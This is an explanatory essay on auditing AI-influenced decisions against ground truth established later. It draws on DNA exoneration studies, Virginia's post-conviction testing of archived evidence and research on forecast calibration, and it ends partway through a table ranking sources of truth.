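# Finding ground truth after the fact to audit AI-influenced decisions

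## How DNA testing exposed false testimony

Judges, doctors and recruiters now make many of their decisions after receiving output from an artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as a score for how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, a mark on a scan where a tumour may be, or a ranked list of job applicants. An AI-influenced decision is any decision that a person or institution makes after receiving such output. For example, a judge who sets bail after reading a computed risk score makes an AI-influenced decision, whether or not the score changed the judge's mind.

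Some of these decisions are wrong, and nobody can tell which when they are made, but later facts sometimes show it. An after-the-fact audit compares each past decision with the ground truth, which is the fact the decision-maker was trying to get right, established independently of the decision. For a radiologist reading a scan, the ground truth is whether the patient had cancer. A biopsy can reveal this, so it can serve as a truth source, meaning a later test, event, review or ruling that an auditor uses to establish ground truth.

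The clearest precedent for such an audit comes from American criminal trials. From 1989 onwards, DNA testing showed that courts had convicted hundreds of innocent people, and researchers could then examine the trial testimony that had helped convict them.

### How a DNA test checks a verdict

In 1979 an Illinois jury convicted Gary Dotson of rape, and he was sentenced to 25 to 50 years in prison. His accuser later recanted, saying she had invented the attack to hide consensual sex with her boyfriend, but the governor refused to pardon Dotson. In 1988 the forensic scientist Edward Blake ran DNA tests on the surviving evidence. The results excluded Dotson as the source of the male DNA and showed that it could have come from the boyfriend. Dotson became the first person in the United States cleared by DNA after conviction (Garrett and Neufeld, 2009, *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful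 Convictions*).

DNA testing compares biological material from the crime, most often semen on swabs that a hospital collected from the victim, with a sample from the convicted person. A laboratory copies the DNA and, in the modern version of the test, measures short repeated sequences at thirteen places on the DNA molecule. If the two profiles differ, the material came from somebody else. *Judging Innocence* (Garrett, 2008) puts the chance of a random match at all thirteen places at one in billions or trillions.

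DNA testing was a rare source of ground truth because it combined three properties. Its result doesn't depend on a witness's memory, a suspect's confession or an analyst's opinion about a hair, so a mistake in any of those cannot carry over into it. The material also lasts, so it can be tested decades later. Raymond Towler had spent nearly 30 years in prison for an attack on two children in Ohio before his exoneration. And the result is close to final in some cases, such as a rape by a lone stranger, where the man who left the semen is the rapist.

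Few cases can be checked this way, though. *The Contribution of Forensic and Expert Evidence to DNA Exoneration Cases* (Cole, Meterko and colleagues, 2022) lists the conditions a case must meet. The offender must have left enough genetic material to analyse, and everyone must agree that whoever left it committed the crime. There must have been no adequate DNA test before trial. A court must have convicted, the evidence must have survived, and the later test must have produced a result that bears on guilt. Most robberies don't meet the first condition, because robbers seldom leave useful biological traces. In many other cases, the evidence hasn't survived. The Innocence Project seeks DNA tests for prisoners who say they are innocent. Its report *DNA Exonerations in the United States (1989 – 2020)* says that 29% of the cases the organisation closed between 2004 and mid-2015 ended because the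 evidence was missing or no longer existed.

DNA testing can also be wrong. By 2007, DNA laboratories in at least seventeen states had suffered serious failures, and in three of the first 200 exonerations, faulty DNA evidence had helped convict the innocent person. But the test can support a conviction as well as undermine one, which makes it more useful as a check. Garrett reports that in roughly 60% of the cases in which the Innocence Project had requested testing, the result pointed to the prisoner's guilt.

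### What the exonerations revealed

The Wilson Center for Science and Justice, at Duke University's law school, now counts 455 DNA exonerations in the United States, after an update that added 80 cases. Other totals differ because compilers apply different rules. The Innocence Project, which stopped its national count at 375 in 2020, included only cases in which DNA was central to the exoneration. The National Registry of Exonerations, a university project, also includes cases in which DNA merely played a part. Its full list, which includes exonerations that didn't involve DNA, had reached 3,646 by the end of 2024, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

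Eyewitnesses were mistaken in 69% of the Innocence Project's 375 cases. West and Meterko (2016), in *Innocence Project: DNA Exonerations, 1989-2014*, reviewed the first 325 exonerations and found that in a third of the misidentification cases, several witnesses had picked the same innocent person. Four had picked Towler's photograph. Witnesses who view the same badly composed set of photographs, or take cues from the same police officer, can all make the same mistake, yet courts tend to treat their agreement as confirmation.

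DNA testing also exposed false confessions. The Duke database now contains more than 100 exonerations that involved one. In nearly all of them, the confession included details that prosecutors said only the real offender could have known, even though the innocent suspect had no first-hand knowledge of the crime.

Estimates of how often faulty or misleading forensic evidence was involved vary even for the same set of people. The Innocence Project gives 43% of its 375 cases, while Cole and colleagues put it at half. To reconcile 46 cases that three archives had classified differently, they re-examined each one and counted 39 as involving such evidence. They broadened the definition somewhat, but most of the reclassifications came from new information about the cases. They tended to find more problems when they read more of a case file, so they regard their figure as an undercount.

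To see whether courts could have found these errors without DNA, Garrett followed the first 200 exonerees through their appeals. Of the 133 whose appeals had produced written decisions, 14% had won a reversal before DNA testing cleared them, or 9% excluding death-penalty cases. He then matched each of the 121 non-capital cases with a randomly chosen conviction for the same crime, in the same state and period, without DNA testing. Those convictions had a reversal rate of 10%, statistically indistinguishable from 9%. The comparison offers no sign that appeal courts were picking out the innocent, though it is imperfect because nobody knows how many people in the matched group were also innocent. Appeal judges were reviewing the same evidence that had misled the jury, with no outside evidence to check it against. No court reversed an exoneree's conviction because of a challenge to an eyewitness,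 and in some cases judges had described the evidence against an innocent person as "overwhelming".

### The transcript study

Brandon Garrett, a law professor, and Peter Neufeld, a co-founder of the Innocence Project, wanted to know what the prosecution's forensic experts had told the juries. When they wrote, DNA had cleared 232 people. They identified 156 whose trials had included forensic testimony and sought the transcripts through lawyers, innocence projects and court clerks. They could not get 14 of the transcripts, which were missing, under seal or had never been prepared. They also excluded five trials in which only the defence had called experts, leaving 137 to study.

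Garrett and Neufeld classed testimony as invalid if its conclusion misstated the empirical data or had no data behind it. This narrow test does not cover whether the technique was reliable, whether the analyst made a mistake in the laboratory, or whether anyone lied. At Dotson's trial, for example, the analyst testified that both Dotson and the man who left the semen had type B blood, which 11% of white people share. The laboratory method was sound, and the 11% was an accurate population figure. But the victim also had type B blood, and her own fluids could have accounted for everything the analyst detected, a problem that specialists call masking. Any man could therefore have left the semen, so the correct figure was 100%, not the 11% the jury heard.

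By this standard, prosecution experts gave invalid testimony in 82 of the 137 trials, or 60%. Testimony was invalid in 57 of the 100 trials with blood-group evidence and 25 of the 65 with microscopic hair comparison, the two most common kinds of evidence. It was also invalid in four of the six trials with bite-mark evidence, compared with one of the thirteen with fingerprints. The 82 trials involved 72 analysts from 52 laboratories, medical practices and hospitals in 25 states, and 61 of the 72 gave invalid testimony in only one trial in the set, so a few notorious analysts cannot account for the problem. Defence lawyers rarely challenged the analysts.

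Garrett and Neufeld sorted the invalid testimony into six kinds. The counts add up to more than 82 because some trials contained more than one kind.

| What the analyst did | Trials | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Presented uninformative evidence as incriminating | 48 | Gary Dotson: gave 11% for the share of men who could be the source, when the test could rule out nobody |
| Explained away evidence of innocence | 23 | Paul Kordonowy: suggested that bacteria had produced a blood-group reading that fitted neither him nor the victim |
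| Gave a wrong figure | 13 | Perry Mitchell: halved a population frequency of 35% to 17.5% |
| Gave a figure with no data behind it | 5 | Bromgard: put the chance that two hairs came from someone else at 1 in 10,000 |
| Claimed a strong probability in words, with no data | 19 | Calvin Scott: called the chance of another person having similar hair remote |
| Declared the defendant to be the source | 6 | Ray Krone: told the jury, "that tooth caused that injury" |

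The method has weak points. The two authors did the main reading themselves, and both had represented people in the sample. Law students checked every transcript, but they could see how the authors had already classified it. The authors did, however, fix their protocol before they started, have outside scientists review the categories, and put the transcripts online, so readers can check any trial and dispute how it was classified.

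The study was possible because DNA results identified trials that had ended in a wrong verdict, and verbatim transcripts let reviewers check what the experts had said against the science. A summary of the laboratory findings would have helped little in Dotson's case, where the fault lay in what the analyst left out when testifying. This seems to be the usual pattern. *Wrongful Convictions and Claims of False or Misleading Forensic Evidence*, a study of 1,391 forensic examinations, attributes most of the errors to something other than a scientist wrongly identifying or classifying the evidence.

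The DNA result showed that a conviction was wrong, but it didn't by itself show which testimony was invalid. In 55 of the 137 trials, the jury convicted an innocent person even though the prosecution's experts said only what the data could support. In 22 of those 55, the experts had presented only evidence that proved nothing or pointed towards innocence. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a wrong decision alone that the advice was bad.

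### Why 60% is not the rate for all trials

Every trial in the sample ended with the conviction of an innocent person. Sexual assault featured in 93% of them, and most dated from the 1980s. The sample also includes only trials, although most American defendants plead guilty. Garrett and Neufeld say the rate of invalid testimony in other cases could be lower or about the same. Prosecutors in hard-fought rape cases may have pressed experts to overstate their findings, which would make the sample worse than average. If they didn't, ordinary trials could be just as bad.

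This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the checked cases differ systematically from the unchecked ones. For example, faulty forensic evidence contributed to half of the DNA exonerations that Cole and colleagues examined, but to only 18% of exonerations without DNA. DNA can reopen only cases with biological evidence, and in those cases an analyst was more likely to have testified about that evidence at trial. Anyone who looked only at the DNA cases would badly overestimate how often faulty forensic evidence contributes to wrongful convictions.

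The FBI reviewed old cases in which its own examiners had compared hairs under a microscope, without first asking whether the defendants were innocent. By March 2015 it had found erroneous statements in 257 of 268 trials with incriminating hair testimony, according to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers' *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*. That is about 96%, compared with 38% of the exonerees' trials. The gap may mean little, because the two reviews covered different examiners and judged them separately, but it is a reason not to assume that exonerees' trials must have had the worst testimony. Unlike the exoneree study, the FBI review had no truth source. Its transcripts could be used to measure how often examiners overstated their findings, but not to determine which defendants were innocent.

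The list of exonerees also lacks cases needed to measure accuracy. A false positive is a "yes" where the truth is "no", such as the conviction of an innocent person. A false negative is a "no" where the truth is "yes", such as a radiologist's report that misses a tumour. Exonerees are all false positives. The list omits guilty people whom juries acquitted and everyone whom juries judged correctly.

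The two standard measures of accuracy, sensitivity and specificity, require counts of all these groups. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test or adviser flags. If 100 patients have cancer and the software flags 85 of them, its sensitivity is 85%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it does not flag. If 900 patients are healthy and the software does not flag 810 of them, its specificity is 90%. Researchers cannot calculate either figure for American juries from the 455 exonerations alone.

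The transcripts also could not show whether the invalid testimony caused the convictions, and Garrett and Neufeld do not claim that it did. Most of the trials had other evidence, usually an eyewitness, and the jury might well have convicted Dotson on his accuser's word alone. Jurors do not give reasons, but in two of the cases a judge sat without a jury and did. In one of these, the trial of Willie Davidson in Virginia, the judge explained that both the scientific evidence and the victim's identification supported the guilty verdict, and cited a figure of 42% for the share of people with Davidson's characteristics. The figure was meaningless, again because of masking. Bad advice was therefore part of the judge's stated reasoning, though this does not establish what the judge would have decided without it.

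### What any after-the-fact audit needs

Like Garrett and Neufeld's study, a check on AI advice needs an independent source of truth, a known set of cases, a record of the advice, and a link between them.

A check can easily lose its independence without anyone noticing. Suppose a hospital checks its cancer-detection software against the diagnosis in each patient's file. If the doctor made that diagnosis after seeing the software's output, the hospital is partly checking the software against itself. A biopsy is a better check if the pathologist reads the tissue without relying on the software's result.

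With a known set of cases, an auditor can say which decisions were eligible for checking, which ones somebody checked, and how the unchecked decisions differ from the checked ones. Garrett had hoped to compare the exonerees with prisoners whose guilt DNA had confirmed, but nobody kept a list of those prisoners. He found 63, knew of at least a hundred more whom he could not identify, and gave up on the comparison. Virginia later came much closer to a known set by testing archived evidence from its old cases, and statisticians can correct for some kinds of selection, but both approaches depend on knowing which cases were in the pool to begin with.

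The record of the advice has to show what the decision-maker saw at the time. Courts produced transcripts mainly for appeals, and crime laboratories did not routinely collect or review their analysts' testimony. An AI system may leave no such record unless somebody arranges to keep one. Rerunning the software years later is a poor substitute if the developer has updated it, because the new version may score the same person differently.

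An audit can fail if nothing links the original decision to the later evidence. For the exonerees, a name and a court file tied the DNA result to a particular trial, and so to a particular expert's testimony. An employer may keep performance reviews in one database and the ranking of job applicants in another, perhaps owned by an outside vendor. Unless some identifier connects the two, the auditor cannot tell which ranking went with which employee.

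## Testing every case: Virginia's archived evidence

Garrett and Neufeld could study only convictions that somebody had already thought worth testing. Virginia tested its old cases whether or not the convicted person claimed to be innocent. Between 2004 and 2017, laboratories ran DNA tests on evidence from hundreds of the state's convictions, and researchers at the Urban Institute, a policy research organisation, used the results to estimate how often the courts had convicted the wrong person. Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues (2017) point out in *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Convictions* that this was the only known project of its kind.

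### How the evidence survived

Mary Jane Burton worked at Virginia's state crime laboratory from 1973 to 1988 as a serologist, a scientist who types blood and other body fluids. The laboratory usually returned evidence to the police after testing it, and the authorities later destroyed almost all of it, in line with state policy. But Burton and the people she trained taped leftover swabs and cuttings to the worksheets in the laboratory's own files, which went into storage at the State Records Center with the samples still attached.

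Some of the staff did this out of habit, not as a plan for future testing. The laboratory did no DNA testing in those years, and it ended the practice in 1989 to meet accreditation standards. All of Virginia's later findings depended on that habit, because when a serologist had sent everything back to the police, there was usually nothing left to test.

The laboratory found the swabs through requests about individual cases. In January 2001 the Innocence Project asked about Marvin Anderson, convicted of a 1982 rape, and the laboratory's director opened the file and found pieces of swab stuck to a worksheet. Virginia passed a law that year letting convicted felons ask a court for DNA testing, and the test excluded Anderson. Prosecutors in Norfolk then asked for the files on Julius Ruffin, who was serving five life sentences, and Arthur Whitfield, who had been identified by two women attacked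 on the same night. DNA excluded both men, and the DNA in Whitfield's two cases was consistent with that of the man whom DNA testing had identified in Ruffin's case.

All three requests had led to exonerations, but they could not show how common such errors were, because someone had a reason to ask about each man. In September 2004 Governor Mark Warner ordered the laboratory to search a random 10% of its serology files for sex-offence cases with surviving evidence. It found 31 cases to test. DNA did not exclude the suspect in 16, was inconclusive in nine and excluded the suspect in six. Three of those six men were exonerated, including Willie Davidson, whose trial judge had relied on a meaningless blood-group figure. The other three either had never been convicted or were, in the local prosecutor's judgement, guilty on other evidence. In December 2005 Warner ordered a search of all the remaining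 files.

### From 534,000 files to 13 exonerations

According to the Virginia State Crime Commission's *Virginia Post-Conviction DNA Testing Program and Notification Project* (2019), laboratory staff searched about 534,000 files by hand and found 3,051, less than 1%, with biological material that appeared suitable for DNA testing. Of these, 2,204 listed at least one suspect, with 3,026 suspects in all.

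Staff then had to find out which suspects the courts had convicted. They asked the state police, prosecutors and court clerks. In 2012 and 2013, a second round of enquiries at 83 courts turned up about 100 convicted people the first had missed. The final list had 969 people, all convicted of felonies against a person, in 860 cases. Evidence from every case went for testing.

DNA testing excluded 84 of the 969 people as the source of the material and did not exclude 251. For another 144, the laboratory obtained a DNA profile but had no sample from the suspect or the victim to compare it with. The remaining 490 results were inconclusive. So only 335 people, about 35%, had a checked case, meaning one in which the truth source yielded an answer. The other 634 had indeterminate cases, in which testing took place but yielded no answer.

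Some indeterminate cases could be resolved with a comparison sample. Winston Scott's case lacked one until he supplied it in 2017. The sample excluded him, and the Supreme Court of Virginia exonerated him of rape in 2019. But of the 144 people whose cases lacked one, 59 had died and staff could not find another 55. A newer test that reads only male DNA didn't help much either. Lawyers and scientists reviewed 421 inconclusive cases for this test and judged 33 worth sending. Twenty-five of these stayed inconclusive, seven needed a comparison sample, and one failed to exclude the convicted man.

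Virginia counts 13 exonerations from the whole effort, far fewer than the 84 exclusions. An exclusion clears somebody only if the real offender must have left the DNA. Staff examined the cases of 18 excluded people who had died and decided that the DNA was relevant to guilt for only 11 of them. The Virginia State Crime Commission concluded that it should have screened the files for this relevance before paying for any tests.

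Dividing 13 by 969 would not give a valid error rate. The 13 include the three men whose cases started the project and the three from the random sample of 31 cases, which are not part of the 860. The other seven came from the full search. Exoneration also normally takes a pardon or a court ruling, so the count depends on which cases somebody pursued to the end, as well as on who was innocent.

### How the Urban Institute estimated the error rate

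The Urban Institute studied a narrower group, people convicted of murder or sexual assault between 1973 and 1987. Its first report, in 2012, covered 715 convictions and estimated that either 5% or 8% were wrongful. The researchers had worked almost entirely from laboratory files, which often left out facts needed to interpret a DNA result, such as whether the victim knew the defendant or how many attackers there were.

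For the 2017 study, Walsh and colleagues sought the court records from 56 courthouses. They visited 31 and received copies by mail from another 18, but the other seven no longer had the files. Some files held full trial transcripts and others only a sentencing report. The researchers sorted every conviction into one of four groups. The table shows how many of the 430 convictions involving sexual assault fell into each group. The first two counts were calculated by subtraction.

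| Outcome code | What the DNA result meant | Convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Indeterminate | No new DNA evidence, or no conclusion about whose it was | 199 |
| Inculpatory | The DNA strengthened the case against the convicted person | 186 |
| Exculpatory but insufficient | The DNA excluded the convicted person, but the circumstances meant that this didn't support a claim of wrongful conviction | 16 |
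| Exculpatory and supportive of exoneration | The DNA excluded the convicted person, and in the circumstances this supported a claim of wrongful conviction | 29 |

The estimate depends on how the exculpatory cases are divided between the two groups, and that division changed after researchers read the court files. Five researchers separately reread each exculpatory case for which they had new information, then agreed on how to classify it. They removed a case from the group that supported exoneration if the court file offered a probable explanation for the DNA result other than innocence.

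In one such case, a man and his co-defendant had been convicted of rape. The laboratory file contained little information about the crime. The court file showed that the co-defendant had pleaded guilty and testified that both men took part, that the man had confessed to attempted rape, and that a urologist had told the court the man might have been impotent at the time. Given these facts, the absence of his DNA was no longer strong evidence of innocence. In another case, a man had pleaded guilty to statutory rape. The court file showed that he had at first denied any contact with the victim and that she had been unsure when she picked him out of a line-up. Nothing in the file explained why his DNA was missing, so the researchers did not change how they had classified the case.

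Walsh and colleagues write that 14 convictions moved out of the group supporting exoneration, but their table shows a fall from 43 to 31, which is 12. No case moved into the group. By either count, more than a third of the cases they reread in that group no longer supported exoneration once they had the court file, even though the DNA result had not changed.

They then limited the estimate to the 430 convictions that involved a sexual assault, because only 20 of the convictions for homicide alone had produced a usable DNA answer. Of these, 231 had a determinate result, and 29 of the 231 (12.6%) supported exoneration.

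The 231 cases were not quite typical of the 430. DNA gave an answer more often in cases less than 40 years old, and more often when the most serious conviction was for rape rather than murder. Walsh and colleagues corrected for this with inverse probability weighting, which gives an answered case more weight if similar cases seldom produced an answer. If only one in three old murder cases gave an answer, each one that did would count three times. The weighted rate is 11.6%, or about 50 of the 430 convictions. The correction assumes that, among cases of the same age and type, the unanswered ones were wrong as often as the answered ones. The data and weights are in a public archive (Walsh 2021, *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Convictions, Virginia, 1973-1987*), and other researchers can apply for access.

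The 2017 estimate is higher than either 2012 figure, even though the researchers removed cases from the count after reading the court files. The main reason seems to be that the estimates use different denominators. Before the researchers added any cases or read the court files, DNA results supported exoneration in 38 of all 715 convictions, or about 5%. That calculation treats every conviction without a DNA answer as correct. The 2017 estimate leaves those convictions out and uses the ones with answers to represent them.

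### How far to trust the 11.6%

Walsh and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound because some of the 29 may have been guilty. Several courthouses had lost their files, so some cases stayed in the group supporting exoneration only because the researchers found no new records on them. Whenever a court file changed a case's code, the change was towards guilt, so some of the missing files may well have had the same effect.

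However, the bound covers only that kind of mistake. Suppose a man accused of rape says that the sex was consensual. His DNA will match whether or not he is telling the truth, and the researchers would code the match as inculpatory. They reread the court files only for exculpatory cases, so wrongful convictions of this sort would be missing from the 29. The unweighted rate, 29 of 231, also has a margin of error of roughly four percentage points.

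The study's estimate may also be slightly too high because of how the researchers assembled the data. They added five early exonerations, reasoning that those cases would have qualified if nobody had tested them beforehand. They saw no sign of other early tests that had failed to clear anyone. But the Virginia State Crime Commission lists only three exonerations from the archive before the random 10% sample, so at least two of the five probably came from that sample. The sample also contained 16 cases in which DNA did not exclude the suspect, and leaving those out would have raised the estimate.

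It is harder to say whether the figure applies outside Virginia. Walsh and colleagues found that courts dismissed 33% of felony cases in Virginia in 1985, and 16% on average across the states they could include. They report that the difference wasn't statistically significant and suggest extending the estimate to other states with caution. Dismissal rates are weak evidence on this point, since two states could dismiss the same share of cases and still convict very different numbers of innocent people.

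### The questions about Burton's own work

Burton's habit of saving swabs made her a hero in Virginia, but her laboratory work has since come under suspicion. Paviour (2023), in *A crime lab scientist's work exonerated 13 people*, reported a whistleblower's concerns and allegations that she had altered evidence. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Virginia Crime Commission to Review Eight Executions* credits Tessa Kramer, a journalist who made a podcast about Burton, with uncovering the concerns, including concerns that Burton testified inaccurately in court. Burton worked on the cases that led to the convictions of eight men whom Virginia executed between 1986 and 1998.

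Virginia is now auditing Mary Jane Burton's work. Arrington's *Mary Jane Burton* (2026) reports that by April 2026 staff had identified 7,547 of her cases and confirmed 1,274 convictions, but still had to check the outcomes for 2,832 named suspects. Eleven people convicted in her cases had already been exonerated. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 430* (2025) requires a panel to review the cases of people who are in prison or were executed or exonerated, along with every case in which she testified. Arrington put the total at 316 cases, and the panel then had no funding. WMRA's *Virginia State Crime Commission appoints panel to review Mary Jane Burton cases* (2026) reported the panel's appointment in September, so the state has not yet determined whether her work was sound.

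The allegations matter less for the DNA results than one might expect, because an outside laboratory did most of the testing and worked from the physical material. A blood group that Burton misread in 1980 could not affect the new result, although a swab that was contaminated or taped into the wrong file could. But DNA from at least 16 cases matched someone in the state's DNA databank whose name did not appear in the case file, and in several of these, including Anderson's, a court later convicted that person of the crime. A mix-up of swabs is unlikely to explain those cases.

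They matter more for the error rate. Walsh and colleagues treat the archive as a nearly unbiased sample because the laboratory assigned cases to serologists at random. Burton's cases therefore resembled her colleagues' when she received them, but they may not have by the time they reached a jury. If she misreported results or overstated them in court, more innocent people may have been convicted in her cases than in the average serologist's, and 11.6% would be too high for Virginia as a whole. The same could be true of the cases handled by people she trained.

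### What audits that start from claims miss

Most checks on old convictions begin when a prisoner claims to be innocent and persuades somebody to look. In a small group of cases, Virginia also left it to the convicted person to request testing. Late in the project, staff found 289 more convicted people in the files whose evidence had mostly gone untested, mainly because federal money covered only violent felonies. The state wrote to tell them they could request a test. It managed to notify 56, and by June 2020 nobody had requested one.

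Some of them had only a few months to reply, and many were presumably guilty. But people had reacted to the project's earlier letters in ways unrelated to guilt. Some distrusted a letter from the government, some didn't understand what they were being asked to do, and others were frustrated because they had moved on with their lives. An audit that examines cases only on request could miss innocent people who react in these ways.

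Even so, exonerations that began with claims can provide an estimate. Gross, O'Brien and colleagues (2014), in *Rate of False Conviction of Criminal Defendants Who Are Sentenced to Death*, relied on the unusual attention that lawyers and courts give to people facing execution, which gives an innocent person on death row a better chance of exoneration than one serving life. But most people sentenced to death later have the sentence reduced to life imprisonment, and their chance of exoneration then drops sharply. Gross and colleagues used survival analysis, which medical researchers use to account for patients who leave a study early, to estimate how many people would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed under a death sentence indefinitely. They concluded that at least 4.1% would have been, and they consider this a conservative estimate of the share who were innocent, since some innocent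 people would never be found.

Their 4.1% is consistent with Virginia's 11.6% because the two figures cover different crimes and use different standards of proof. Gross and colleagues count only people whom the legal system would eventually clear, which makes their figure a minimum. The Urban Institute counts convictions that the DNA gave researchers reason to doubt, including many that no court has overturned.

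Claims also come only from people who are able to make them. Before states passed laws on DNA testing after conviction, a prisoner who wanted a test could face filing deadlines or a rule that old evidence examined with a new method didn't count as newly discovered. Only Illinois and New York had such laws before a US Department of Justice report recommended easier access in 1999, and 40 states adopted them within five years of the report. In *DNA Laws and the Pursuit of Racial Justice*, d'Este and Yuchtman (2026) used the different adoption dates to measure the laws' effects. They compared exonerations before and after each state acted, among people serving life sentences for sex offences.

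Exonerations of Black prisoners in this group rose by nearly 200%, which the economists estimate meant 50 to 60 more people over 15 years. Among other prisoners, DNA exonerations also rose, but total exonerations did not. d'Este and Yuchtman infer that these prisoners could already use other routes, such as exposing police misconduct, and that DNA testing partly replaced those routes. Black prisoners had less access to them, perhaps because of poor legal representation or discrimination, so for many of them a DNA test was the only route to exoneration. The laws had a larger effect on Black exonerations where they gave more prisoners access to testing, and in states with a history of greater racial hostility, which supports this explanation.

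The main analysis includes only people convicted before their state passed its law, so the laws could not have changed which of them were innocent, but they did change which innocent people appeared on the list of exonerees. A researcher who relied on that list before the laws passed would have underestimated how many wrongly convicted prisoners were Black, and nothing in the list would have revealed the mistake.

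## Deciding what counts as an error and what can settle it

Someone has to interpret even a DNA result, as the researchers in Virginia found when they read the court files. An auditor of AI-influenced decisions therefore has to decide, before checking any case, what "wrong" will mean and which truth source can show it.

### Three meanings of "wrong"

A decision is wrong in fact if it doesn't match the ground truth, as when a jury convicts an innocent person. It is wrong on the evidence if it was a poor choice given what the decision-maker knew then, or could easily have found out. It is wrong by the rule if it broke the law, guideline or policy that applied at the time.

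A decision can be wrong in one of these ways and not in the others. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) describes a trainee doctor who sees a patient with shortness of breath, assumes pneumonia and prescribes antibiotics without considering a blood clot in the lung. If the patient has pneumonia and recovers, the diagnosis was right in fact but wrong on the evidence, because the trainee never checked for the clot. Conversely, a jury can weigh honest testimony sensibly and still convict an innocent person. Appeal courts mostly ask whether a trial followed the rules, which is one reason they seldom reversed the convictions that DNA evidence later overturned.

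Which kind of error to count depends on the purpose of the audit. A hospital deciding whether to keep a diagnostic tool needs to count errors in fact. A disciplinary panel needs to count errors on the evidence, because it would be unfair to blame a doctor for lacking a test result that didn't exist yet. A regulator checking compliance needs to count errors by the rule. Auditors can record all three in separate columns. They should also assess the AI's advice separately from the human decision, since a doctor may reject bad advice or misuse good advice.

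Reviewers find it hard to judge a decision on the evidence once they know how it turned out. Van Sassen and colleagues asked 62 supervisors to grade six cases like the pneumonia one, each with either a good or a bad ending but the same reasoning by the trainee. On a scale where 6 is a pass, the average grade was 6.26 with a good ending and 5.25 with a bad one. In *Investigators are human too*, by Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), 212 people read about hospital incidents and held the staff more responsible when the patient died than when the patient suffered little or no harm. Patient-safety experts showed the same tendency to a lesser extent. An auditor who wants to know whether a decision was wrong on the evidence should therefore withhold the outcome and give reviewers the file as it stood when the decision was made.

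### When a 10% risk comes true

Suppose software tells a surgeon that a tumour has a 10% chance of being malignant, and it turns out to be malignant. This doesn't show that the forecast was bad, because if it was sound, one in ten such tumours is malignant. A benign result wouldn't have proved the forecast right either. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a paper on judging the decisions of language models, makes the general point that an outcome usually depends partly on chance.

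Auditors need to check forecasts in groups. A tool is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so about 10% of the patients with a 10% forecast should turn out to have cancer. An auditor can collect all the forecasts near 10% and count the cancers, but needs many forecasts to do this well. Even if every patient's true risk is 10%, the count will usually vary by chance from 4 to 16 among 100 patients, and from about 81 to 119 among 1,000. A cancer rate of 15% would therefore be weak evidence against the tool in a group of 100 patients, but strong evidence in a group of 1,000.

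Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through the case of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often use 10% as the threshold for more extensive surgery. Of 894 women in the test, ADNEX put 316 below that threshold, and 20 of them had cancer. Those 20 are 6% of the group, which is consistent with predicted risks under 10%, so they don't by themselves show that the model was wrong. Its error is visible only across all 894 women. ADNEX's predicted probabilities added up to about 353 cancers, but there were 434, or 23% more than predicted.

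An overall total can hide errors that cancel out, such as forecasts that are too high for older women and too low for younger ones, so auditors plot predicted against observed rates for each band of risk and repeat the plot for important subgroups. Even a perfectly calibrated tool can be no help in choosing whom to operate on, as would happen if it gave every woman the average risk.

The missing quality is discrimination, meaning that people who have the condition get higher forecasts than people who don't. The usual measure is the chance that the tool ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. ADNEX scored 0.91. Dividing all its forecasts by 100 would leave that score unchanged, but no woman would then reach the threshold for extensive surgery, so an audit has to report both qualities.

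The Brier score combines them. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A 10% forecast scores 0.81 when the event happens and 0.01 when it doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the event happens a tenth of the time, a forecaster who always says 10% averages 0.09, one who always says 50% averages 0.25, and one who always says 1% averages 0.098. The accurate forecast has the best average score, but it is only slightly better than the 1% forecast.

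Advice from a chatbot is harder to score because it often comes without a number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, list three signs of a language model's confidence: the probabilities it assigns to words internally, the confidence it states, and behaviour such as hedging. A model can be well calibrated on one and badly on another. The decision-maker usually sees only the text, so the auditor should score the confidence expressed there. Developers' figures are unlikely to help, since Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the published reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

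### Ranking the truth sources

For errors in fact, the table ranks five kinds of truth source from strongest to weakest and puts the same four questions to each.

| Truth source | Is it independent of the advice? | How often is it wrong? | How long does it take? | Whom does it cover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical trace, such as DNA or a biopsy | Yes, if the analyst hasn't seen the advice | Rarely, and mostly through mishandling | Days or weeks once somebody orders the test | Cases that left a trace somebody kept |
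| Later event, such as a death or a loan default | Only if the decision couldn't affect it | Records are usually right, but the event may have another cause | Months or years | Often only people who received one of the possible decisions |
| Reversal by an authority, such as an appeal court | Partly, since the authority may see the same advice | Hard to know, because few rulings get a further check | Months or years | Cases that somebody contested |
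| Blinded expert review | Yes, if the blinding works | Often in hard cases | Minutes or hours per case | Any case with a good file |
| Agreement among people or models | Seldom | Hard to know, because shared mistakes look like agreement | Minutes | Almost any case |

Weaker sources tend to be quicker and cover more cases, so an auditor will feel pressure to rely on them. One compromise is to check every case against a weak source and a random sample against a strong one too. The auditor can then compare the two on the sample to estimate how often the weak source is wrong.

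A physical trace comes first because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the case. DNA is the strongest example, though people can still mishandle it. The National Institute of Justice's *Wrongful Convictions and DNA Exonerations* (2017) describes how Dewayne Jackson was wrongly convicted after a mix-up swapped his DNA sample with his cousin's. The error came to light years later, when the cousin's conviction for another crime led to a match.

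A later event is also a fact, not an opinion, but it ranks lower because the decision may have helped cause it.

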